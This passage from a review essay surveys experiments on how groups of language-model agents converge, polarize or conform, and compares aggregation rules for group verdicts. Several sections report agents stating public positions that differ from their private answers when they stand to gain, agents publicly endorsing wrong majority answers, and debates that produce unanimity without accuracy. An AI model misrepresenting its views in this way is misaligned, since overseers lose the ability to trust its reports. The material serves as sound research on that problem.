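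A second questionnaire measures equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to cause harm. The paper reports that equal concern rose across the pooled models, but its estimates for individual models don't support this. Equal concern fell significantly in three of the six and rose significantly in none, while willingness to cause harm rose significantly in five. Greater tolerance of harm therefore seems to explain the shift better than greater impartiality does. Pooling private facts probably doesn't explain it, because copies of one model that read the same dilemma have none to share.

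### Blame and traffic accidents

When different models disagree from the start, it matters which of them gives way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes posted on Reddit. The possible verdicts were that the writer was at fault, that the writer wasn't, that everybody was, that nobody was, or that the post gave too little information.

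When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of disputes when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% and Gemini in 41.2%. GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed at first and then agreed in 24.5% of all disputes. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1%, at least 21.4% must have ended with Claude accepting GPT-4.1's first verdict, which was usually that the writer was not at fault.

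This changed when the models spoke in turn. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same first verdict in 66.1% of disputes when neither had seen the other's answer. They agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 readily adopted Claude's verdict if it had not yet stated its own, whereas Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when answering independently. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked the models to give consensus more weight, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often in discussions with Claude and eighteen times as often in discussions with Gemini.

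Two models choosing among five verdicts could settle on one that neither gave at first, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen don't report how often this happened. When the models spoke in turn, the second gave no independent verdict in that run, so its answer can't be compared with a starting position.

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The models voted privately on each case and, if they disagreed, debated it for up to five rounds. They were unanimous in 364 cases at the first vote and in 947 by the end.

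The researchers measured how much each attribute, such as age or species, affected the models' choices, and compared these effects with those for millions of people in an earlier online experiment. The average gap between models and people rose from 0.209 in the first votes to 0.315 in the final decisions. For the choice between humans and animals, the gap rose from 0.030 to 0.368, because the models' preference for saving humans became nearly absolute while people's was more moderate. The gaps for age and gender narrowed slightly.

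The agents had only two options and debated only when each option had a supporter, so every debated decision matched some member's first vote. A group's pattern over many cases can still be more extreme than any member's. If five agents each vote independently to save the humans in 80% of cases, a majority vote saves them in 94%, even though no agent changes its vote. Todorov and colleagues compare the final decisions with all the first votes pooled together, rather than with the majority of first votes in each case, so some of the increase may come from combining votes. Debate also moved individual agents. The gap for the Qwen model rose from 0.111 to 0.320, and all five models ended with nearly the same preferences.

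### Naming games

Agents can also influence one another without giving reasons. In a naming game, a population tries to settle on a shared word. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used a version with two words:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word without seeing the other's choice.
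3. If the words match, both agents gain points. If they don't, both lose a smaller number of points.
4. Each agent adds the two choices and the result to its memory, which covers only its most recent games.
5. The program picks another pair, and play continues until everyone uses the same word or time runs out.

Neither word is worth more than the other, and agents earn a reward only for matching their current partner. An agent's choice before it has any memories shows its individual preference. To study large populations with less computation, Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing each word given every possible memory, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. The simulations closely matched games between live models.

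The experiments covered eleven pairs of words and four models, with each population made up of 24 copies of one model. Some populations amplified a preference. Agents that already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than expected from that lean. In other populations, agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African". Some populations even reversed a preference, with agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" settling on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although the individual preferences were almost identical.

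A simplified example shows how neutral agents can produce a biased result. Suppose a population starts evenly split between words A and B, and agents keep their word until they meet a mismatch. After a mismatch, the agent that used A switches with probability 0.6 and the agent that used B switches with probability 0.5. The chance that only the first switches is 0.3, and the chance that only the second does is 0.2, so B gains a user three times for every two times it loses one. In a population of N agents, the probability that everyone ends up using B is

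1 / (1 + (2/3)^(N/2)).

That is 60% for two agents, 88% for ten and 99% for 24. Luck can decide the outcome in a small population, but it averages out in a large one, where even a slight difference in how agents respond to failure is enough to decide the outcome.

Population size had the same effect in the simulated models. In four increasingly large populations of GPT-4o agents, "African" won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of the runs. The size at which one word always wins ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents, so a test with two or three would have missed it. A population with only two words to choose from can't settle on anything outside its members' options, but after a reversal it uses the word that its members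 were less likely to choose alone.

### Do the models just remember the game?

In an earlier experiment, the same team found that a preference emerged among neutral agents. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the language models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. A model that recognises the game may just reproduce known results, because it may have learned from that data that players should repeat a successful choice and that such games usually converge. The two critics also argued that convergence is trivial when agents keep the last word that worked.

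Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models don't seem to recognise a population game. When asked, every model they tested identified the game in the prompt as one against a single opponent. Keeping the first successful word works well against one opponent, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different words. They add that small groups of agents committed to another word could overturn an established one, which shouldn't happen if the others were just repeating whatever had worked. Even without committed agents, some Llama 3.1 populations dropped a word they had agreed on.

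The reply is most convincing on bias. A model can't use the fact that players converge to predict which of two equally good words will win, so remembered results can't easily explain why different models favour different words. The reply is less convincing on convergence itself, because a general habit of repeating successes may well contribute, wherever a model learned it. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that models may infer such a strategy, and they see no problem with this because the prompt rewards matching.

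### Biased consensus as a physical process

Debates can amplify a small lean in much the same way. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Agents in a debate tend to adopt one another's answers, much as atoms in a magnet tend to line up with their neighbours. Randomness in how the language model picks its words disturbs the agents' agreement, as heat disturbs the atoms' alignment. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature.

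For a choice between two answers, let m be the share of agents giving the first answer minus the share giving the second. In simplified form, Okawa's equation is

m(next round) = tanh[(J × m(this round) + h) / T].

Here J is the pull of the other agents' answers, h is an agent's own lean towards the first answer, and T is the temperature. J grows with the number of answers each agent reads. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

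Suppose h is 0.05 and T is 1, so about 52.5% of agents choose the first answer when they answer alone. If J is 0.5, discussion raises this to about 55%, where it stays. If J is 2, the share rises to 57% in the second round, 67% in the third and 81% in the fourth, and it levels off at 98%. The behaviour changes where J/T is about 1. This change is sharp in a very large group but gradual in a debate of three to ten agents.

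Okawa tested the theory on choices with no correct answer, such as choosing between two symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. At low temperatures, a weak preference grew into near-unanimous agreement within a few rounds. The same thing happened on more practical tasks. When agents recommended investments, they concentrated on US stocks, and when GPT-3.5 agents judged answers from AI systems, they came to favour those written by GPT-3.5. Raising the temperature or mixing agents with different temperatures reduced these biases. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek also converged less strongly on the biased choice than groups of identical agents.

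Agents can reach near-unanimity at a low temperature without influencing one another. If J is zero, meaning that agents ignore each other, a lean of 0.05 at a temperature of 0.02 still makes about 99% of them choose the same answer. Growth in bias from one round to the next is better evidence of influence, and Okawa reports it. But the strength of the pull varies a great deal between models. In Okawa's estimates from the debates, DeepSeek had the strongest pull towards others' answers, while GPT models had negative values, which in the equation would weaken a shared lean. The results are averages over agents, so they don't show whether any group chose a portfolio more concentrated than every member's first proposal.

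### Direct tests of polarization

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tried to reproduce the French experiment in which discussion strengthened students' attitudes to de Gaulle and Americans. They gave four agents starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. The agents discussed a question until they agreed, then gave new individual ratings. Polarization would have raised the average above its starting value of 1.5.

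The agents' average position fell during discussion by a mean of 0.09 across 24 configurations, which combined three models with different prompt wordings. The shifts had a standard deviation of 0.56, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.11 and the result is consistent with no shift. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests that the agents compromised.

Liu and colleagues then tested five possible causes by adding a sentence to every agent's profile. They expected four to increase polarization and one to reduce it.

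| What the added sentence concerns | Predicted effect on the shift | Measured effect | Clearly as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what one really thinks | Increase | +0.09 | No |
| Finding new arguments easier to accept | Increase | +0.19 | No |
| Caring about the question | Increase | −0.08 | No |
| Treating the question as one of fact | Increase | −0.03 | No |
| Not wanting to hold the group up | Decrease | −0.23 | Yes |

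None of the four proposed causes produced polarization. The sentence about saying what they think made agents talk roughly two and a half times as much, but their ratings stayed near the middle. The result for new arguments is less certain, because the figures are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.4.

The experiment also couldn't have shown a group ending beyond all its members on the side it favoured, because one agent started at the top of the scale. The baseline discussions were very short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns among four agents. Telling agents to welcome new arguments also doesn't give them any, so a fair test of the explanation based on an uneven stock of arguments would have to give each agent different ones. Liu and colleagues show that discussion among agents with a shared lean doesn't automatically produce polarization, but they don't rule it out.

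### Discussion that leaves answers where they were

Qian's committees included newer models such as GPT-5.6 and kept their first answers in more than nine out of ten cases. In a follow-up experiment, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The agent that received the objection expressed disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% without the intervention, but changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

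Objections affected an agent's reasons more than its answer. On a seven-point scale, Qwen3.8-27B's agreement with its own earlier statement fell from 6.74 after filler text to 5.81 after an argument, in exchanges where both agents leaned towards disagreement. The agreement of another model, Inkling, barely changed. Stating an answer had a far larger effect. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% when it had read only the question, and 93.0% by its next turn, when the text included its own answer. A researcher who measured certainty only before and after a debate could easily mistake this increase for polarization.

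Qian thinks the answers rarely changed because all the agents had the same information, and suggests giving them different information or tools. This fits the explanation that human groups polarize because of an uneven stock of arguments. However, Qian reports how often answers changed but not in which direction, so we can't tell from the few changes whether groups became more extreme.

### Populations that cross to the other side

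Larger populations can move against their initial majority. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Each agent started at either strong disagreement or strong agreement, the two ends of a seven-point scale. In each exchange, one agent argued its view and another accepted, rejected or ignored it. The program then moved the second agent's rating one step towards the first agent's, one step away, or not at all.

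The researchers also varied who could talk to whom, from networks that linked mainly agents on opposite sides to networks that linked mainly those on the same side. Agents running Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, moved towards agreement when opposite sides mixed. Agents running Gemma 3, a model of similar size, kept almost exactly the same positions, even when the population was evenly split. They began to change position only when they could also see how their neighbours' opinions were distributed.

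In one condition with that information, 70% of the Llama agents started out strongly disagreeing and 30% strongly agreeing, and every link connected agents on opposite sides. About 90% of the agents ended at "agree", which is the opposite of polarization. Separating the two sides preserved much more of the original division.

The outcome "agree" was within the starting range, but no agent started there, so no agent endorsed it before discussion. This outcome is partly a result of how the simulation works. Agents chose whether to accept an argument, and the program moved them one step each time they accepted. An agent that began at "strongly disagree" therefore had to pass through positions it had not stated itself. Cau and colleagues would have had to ask the agents for their own ratings to find out whether they endorsed "agree".

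### How far the findings reach

These experiments differ too much to support a general law. Many used models from 2024 and 2025, some of them small enough to run on a personal computer, and newer models may behave differently. The newer models in Qian's experiment moved little, but they were also answering opinion questions and had no shared goal of consensus. The experiments also gave agents different instructions, which directly affect how much they move. Keshmirian and colleagues told agents to work towards a shared judgment, Flint and colleagues rewarded them for matching, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen at first told them not to change a verdict just to agree. Until someone runs the same models in two of these settings, a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

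The human explanations for polarization don't carry over easily either. Copies of one model have mostly the same arguments available, which could explain why Liu's and Qian's groups hardly shifted, but not why Keshmirian's groups did, since those were copies too. None of these experiments shows that language models compare themselves with their peers as people do. Agents may instead move towards an answer that the underlying model favours, whatever the group's starting average. An operator who knows only that a panel leans towards approving something therefore can't predict whether discussion will strengthen that lean, leave it unchanged or reverse it.

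A better test would use the operator's own models, prompts and group size. It would start agents away from the ends of the scale, so that each group had room to move past its most extreme member, and record each agent's answer several times before any discussion. A comparison group would get the same number of chances to revise without reading anyone else's answers. The researchers would report how far the average moved and also how many groups ended outside their members' starting range, as Schkade and colleagues did for juries.

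## Agreement that agents state but may not hold

An experiment that records only what agents say to one another can't show whether they accept it. Psychologists distinguish public compliance (outwardly going along with a group) from private acceptance (adopting the group's answer as one's own).

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the standard illustration. Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth, which people working alone almost never got wrong. Each student sat with a group of Asch's confederates, who on most trials all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. The students repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time, though roughly a quarter of them never did. In a variation, the student wrote answers down privately while the others spoke, and agreed with the majority far less often. Much of the original agreement was therefore compliance,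 although some students told Asch afterwards that they had thought the majority must be right.

### The trip to Abilene

In 1974, the management expert Jerry Harvey described how a group can mislead itself without confederates like those Asch instructed. One afternoon in Coleman, Texas, Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey agreed, provided his mother-in-law wanted to go, and she said of course she did. The drive was hot and the food was bad. Back home, all four admitted they hadn't wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

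All four family members publicly supported the trip, though none of them wanted to go. If each person backs a plan whenever the others seem to want it, one idle suggestion can produce a unanimous yes, whatever the four people want. So a unanimous public vote doesn't guarantee any private support. The hospital's reviewers also reached a result that nobody wanted, but each of them had voted against one of the conditions, while a record of the family's discussion would contain no objection.

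In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) set up something similar with AI agents. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a norm, such as an order to return to the office. The instructions told 16 of them that they privately opposed the norm and wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64–94% of these opponents conformed in public. When YS removed the wish to fit in and a hint that everyone else approved, 52–92% still did. YS then used a scripted message to object to the norm and ask whether anyone else felt the same. This raised open opposition by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models.

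These figures probably overstate the resemblance to Abilene. The scoring counts a neutral remark as conforming, and YS had assigned the agents their private views as parts to play. The protocol also collects private views only before the discussion, so an agent that changed its mind would count as conforming.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) compares the public and private answers an agent gives after reading the same messages. Two copies of one model discuss a decision, such as whether to submit a paper early. On every turn, each agent states its position once for its partner and once off the record. Without added pressure, the two positions of the agent under study differed about 3% of the time, compared with about 40% when that agent had something to gain from agreeing, such as help with a future grant. The latter rate ranged from 9%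 for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When background information strengthened the agent's own position instead, the rate stayed close to zero, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase. Like other researchers who collect private answers, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat them as beliefs.

Agents can keep quiet about their acceptance of an answer as well as their dissent. Huang and colleagues found that when three of ten agents kept pushing a false answer, the others gave it in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%.

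### Looking for the step behind an abandoned answer

All of this evidence consists of what models write when someone asks them. Ni and Zou looked for evidence inside the model. They first tried to read an agent's preferred answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter, but the method failed a basic check. A coordinator told agents which letter to report whatever they thought, and in 1,000 cases the reading never ranked the agent's own letter first. So they looked instead for a step in the reasoning that nobody states:

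1. The agent completes a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To reach Madrid, it has to work out that the country is Spain.
2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The agent completes the statement again. At the moment its answer begins, the researchers check its internal activity for "Spain", a word that appears nowhere in the discussion.

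A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity in a middle layer into a ranking of the words the model is poised to produce. Ni and Zou counted a hit when the unstated step ranked in the top 100 of the model's vocabulary, which had at least 128,000 entries. They then subtracted the hit rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the unstated step ranked in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated place, and the highest possible score is 1. Ni and Zou tested only facts the model had learned, and they fixed the layers and predictions for each model before collecting its test data.

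The table shows the share of agents that gave in to three peers and the average score among those agents. For the last two columns, the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Score | Gave in, answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
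| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that said "Rome" often still represented "Spain". But the traces are mostly faint. If only a top-10 rank counts as a hit, the score with the answer visible falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others.

When peers asserted the wrong country along with its capital, agents gave in about as often as before or more often, up to 97% for Llama. But when peers accepted the right country and got only its capital wrong, between 0% and 24% of agents gave in.

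### What hiding the earlier answer shows

The agent's first answer, "Madrid", normally stays in the transcript, so the agent could infer Spain from it. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". Agents that gave in still represented the original step in all four models. They also did so when they had never answered before the peers spoke. A model can therefore work out the step from the question alone while stating the majority's answer.

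When agents could not see their own previous answers, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, while Llama gave in less often. Whether a debate procedure shows agents these answers can therefore matter as much as what their peers say.

The control also makes the result harder to interpret. If a model works out "Spain" afresh whenever it reads the question, finding "Spain" may show only that the model has processed the question, not that the agent still holds its old view. But models don't always compute this step. When a coordinator told agents to state a particular wrong answer whatever they believed, the score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other three. Those agents were following an order, so their low scores can't mean that the wrong answer had persuaded them. Llama's 0.03 is therefore no evidence that its agents accepted what their peers said.

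Agents that gave in also showed traces of the step behind their peers' answer, such as Italy when that answer was Rome. For many questions, the step is only associated with the answer, and Ni and Zou don't claim that agents infer the step. But on average these agents represented both steps, so "dissent" is a strong word for what the lens detects.

### Steering and internal votes

If the retained step still has some influence, strengthening it might bring the original answer back. Ni and Zou added the lens's pattern for the original step to the internal activity of agents that had given in. At the best strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated step. Adding the step's pattern didn't restore the answer in Gemma or Llama, although adding the pattern for the original answer itself worked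 in all four models. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, so the figures for the two Qwen models are probably somewhat too high. The failures in Gemma and Llama don't prove that the step has no influence there, since adding the pattern once, at one point, may miss how the model uses the step.

Ni and Zou tried counting these internal traces as votes in unscripted debates among three copies of each model. They gave each agent's vote to the first-round answer that its internal activity ranked highest. After one exchange, the most common stated answer was right at least as often as the most common internal vote for every model. For Qwen3.6-27B, the stated answer was right 78% of the time and the internal vote 70%.

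In later rounds of those debates, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while the accuracy of its internal votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Of 648 agents that had been right after the first exchange, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given yet, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. Conformity can't explain this pattern. A check for degenerate output didn't explain it either, and Ni and Zou offer no other explanation. The steadiness of the internal votes means less than it seems to, because agents could vote only for first-round answers, so the votes couldn't reflect a switch to a new one. If two of the three copies made the same switch, the group would return an answer that none of its members had given one round earlier, without any social pressure.

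### Second thoughts without peers

Agents may also change their answers simply because a procedure asks them to think again. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether programs were correct. Each model first judged alone, then read the other six models' verdicts with short extracts of their reasoning and judged again, for three rounds. The main comparison covers 291 programs on which every model gave a readable verdict every time.

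| | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Correct majority verdicts | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

One round of debate removed nearly all the disagreement but hardly changed the accuracy. Before the debate, the panel was wrong about 24 programs and split on 16 of them, so split votes flagged two thirds of its errors. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22 programs and unanimous on all of them. Replacing one judge's vote with test results, as Shu did in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, could correct two of the panel's verdicts before the debate but none after it.

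When a judge changed its verdict after the first exchange, it moved towards the majority of its peers 96.3% of the time. Shu's control runs suggest that something other than conformity explains most of the convergence. The judges were unanimous at the start on 43.2% of the 280 programs with usable results in every condition.

| What the judges received before judging again | Unanimous afterwards |
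|---|---|
| A request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Their peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| Their peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking judges to reconsider, without showing them any peers, produced about four fifths of the increase. Judges changed their verdicts about equally often in all four conditions. The displayed verdicts affected the direction of the changes. In the random condition, 89.5% of changes were toward the random majority. Seeing the peers' reasons added only 4.3 percentage points.

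This weakens the case for both persuasion and compliance. A judge that reaches a verdict without seeing any peers is giving its own answer, so much of the unanimity in Shu's debates may be sincere in that sense, which is the only one that applies here. The unanimity is still poor evidence that the verdict is right, because agreement rose sharply while accuracy did not change.

The main comparison excluded more than half of the original 600 programs, mostly because one model gave unreadable replies. The panel had disagreed about the excluded programs unusually often, so the remaining ones were easier than average. The pattern was the same without that model and in a smaller test on mathematical problems, where one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%.

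*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for individual agents. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. Each agent answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its same first answer: without peers, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

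Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 46.9% when they could see their peers' answers. Without the solo run, researchers might have attributed all the changes in the second run to the group. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. Agents did this in 29.3% of the cases where they had kept their answer alone. Of the 2,436 changes that agents made after seeing their peers' answers, only 39.4% meet this definition, and 295 were to an option that no peer had chosen.

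The no-peer rate varies with the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same questions, it was 12% for one DeepSeek model and 74% for one Qwen model. On a harder set, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The stricter definition also doesn't isolate compliance, because an agent may sincerely treat four peers' answers as evidence.

### Wrong answers with no speaker

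Asch's students heard the wrong answer from other people. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested what happens when the wrong answer isn't attributed to anyone. Six small open models answered a question, read six lines that each asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct answer.

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
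|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Naming ordinary speakers made the models slightly less likely to switch. The expert panel raised the switching rate by only 12.9 points, and the rate was already high without any source. Rewording each line made almost no difference, but the rate fell to 15.2% when the asserted option didn't exist. The models seem to treat an asserted answer as evidence, much as they would a line in a reference work. Repeating one line could be more persuasive than attributing the answer to several speakers, so the number of agents that appear to agree is a poor measure of the pressure on a model.

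All six models have 9 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may be harder to sway, although in the one family that Hu and Qu tested at several sizes, the bigger models switched more often. The result is also relevant to *Silent Dissent*, whose scripted peers repeated a single sentence word for word. Ni and Zou acknowledge that part of such conformity occurs even without a speaker.

### AI groups and the people they replay

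People also converge when they talk, so high agreement among agents means little without a human comparison. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) makes this comparison using 100 recorded human discussions of a well-known logic puzzle, in which people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. Shao replayed each discussion with AI agents, giving each agent one participant's initial answer.

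About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always spoke, so the fairest comparison uses only the 45 human groups in which every person took part. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of those groups. When agents replayed the same groups using a DeepSeek model, all members ended with the same answer in 85.2% of groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but a second one, based on the answers people submitted, gave nearly identical gaps.

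Hiding the agents' messages from one another showed that the two modes agree for different reasons.

| | Full agreement, messages hidden | Full agreement, messages visible | Agreement on a wrong answer, hidden | Agreement on a wrong answer, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat mode | 31.0% | 87.0% | 4.7% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode | 91.0% | 100% | 0% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on seeing other agents' messages. In reasoning mode, agents mostly dropped the answers Shao gave them and reached the correct one on their own, possibly because the puzzle is famous. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Of the 100 human groups, 13% agreed on a wrong answer to the original puzzle.

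Agents don't always converge more than people do. In a small classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the replayed agents held on to their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the students did. That comparison covered only five groups and a question with no correct answer, so it is weak evidence of a general difference between puzzles and opinions.

### When a correct peer is present

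A defender of debate can reply that an agent is often right to adopt its peers' answer. Hao and colleagues' results give this some support, because agents were somewhat more likely to switch to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Agents that began with a wrong answer and had at least one correct peer switched to the correct answer 33.1% of the time, while agents that began with the correct answer switched to a peer's wrong one 24.4% of the time. Both figures adjust for how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

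How much this helps depends on how many peers are correct. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues gave agents answers from four peers and controlled which answers were correct.

| Correct peers out of four | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Accuracy is high when a group needs discussion least. If three of four peers are correct, a simple vote returns the right answer. Discussion would be most valuable when a single agent is correct and has to persuade the rest, but in that case the agent ended up correct only 14% of the time. In the ordinary debates, almost half of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong on reflection had no correct peer, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority.

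The gains and losses cancelled out at group level. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.2% of the time at first. This rose to 77.35% whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, while using 57% more text.

Mansuri and colleagues offer a simple model of when discussion can do better. Suppose agents withhold their dissent at rate c, come to adopt an answer they have stated at rate a, and move towards the correct answer at a net rate γ. Discussion can then overturn a wrong majority only if

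c < γ / (γ + a).

Agents must voice their dissent more than half the time if they correct themselves as fast as they absorb what they have said, and more than three quarters of the time if they absorb it three times as fast as they correct themselves. In this model, an agent that complies by repeating an answer it doesn't hold soon comes to give that answer in private as well.

Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to follow their peers to be more independent. This reduced both helpful and harmful changes of answer, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Mansuri and colleagues instead told agents not to withhold dissent, and discussion then improved accuracy more than it did without that instruction. The difference makes sense if the main problem is that agents don't voice correct answers, since an agent that resists its peers also resists the one that is right.

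## Aggregation procedures compared

A system that returns one joint answer has to combine what its agents say, whether or not they have discussed the question. Several procedures can do this without producing contradictions, but they give different results for the hospital's dataset, where each of the three reviewers denies a different condition and all three oppose the release.

| Procedure | Anonymised? | Consent covers the use? | Recipient authorised? | Release? |
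|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions, then apply the hospital's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote only on the release | No finding | No finding | No finding | No |
| Fixed order, release last | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed order, release first | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimity, otherwise leave open | Open | Open | Open | No |
| Closest consistent set | Tie | Tie | Tie | No |
| Most representative member's set | Tie | Tie | Tie | No |

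Under a fixed order, the group takes one question at a time and adopts the majority answer unless its earlier answers already imply the opposite. If the release question comes last, the three approved conditions force a yes. If it comes anywhere else, the group refuses release and must then reject whichever condition comes last, because it has already approved the other two. If the four questions were put in random order, the hospital would release the data one time in four.

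The ranked agenda rule, one of the methods in Slavkovik's course, considers answers in order of support, starting with the most supported. Here that is the unanimous no on the release. Unanimous answers always come first, and they can't conflict because every member holds all of them, so the group never overrides a unanimous view. The three conditions are tied at two votes to one, so a tie-break has to determine which of them fails.

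Unanimity avoids contradiction by letting the group leave questions open, but letting individual members leave questions open does not guarantee consistency. In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) studied groups whose members label each argument in a dispute as accepted, rejected or undecided. They showed that choosing the most common label for each argument can still produce an inconsistent set of labels.

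### Finding the closest consistent set

A distance-based rule selects the consistent judgment set that differs least from the members' sets taken together. The difference is usually measured by Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets give different answers. In the hospital case, those questions are the three conditions and the release.

| Possible group answer | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Total |
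|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A's set | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reviewer B's set | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reviewer C's set | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| All conditions hold, release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| No condition holds, don't release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The remaining three consistent sets each deny two conditions and have a total of 5. The rule therefore produces a tie between the reviewers' own sets, none of which includes a decision to release the data.

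On a checklist like the hospital's, this rule never releases data when every reviewer opposes the release. Suppose all n reviewers oppose it and d of them, at least one, deny a particular condition. Changing the group's answer on the release from yes to no lowers the total distance by n. Changing its answer on that condition to no adds n − 2d. Together the two changes lower the total by 2d, so a set of answers that includes yes to the release can't be the closest.

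The result depends, however, on what the designer includes in the distance. If the distance covers only the three conditions, releasing has a total of 3 and each reviewer's set still has 4, so the hospital releases the data. It also releases the data when the distance includes the conclusion, if the checklist splits each condition into four questions that always have the same answer. Releasing then has a total of 15, compared with 16 for each reviewer's set, so splitting the questions is enough to overrule all three reviewers.

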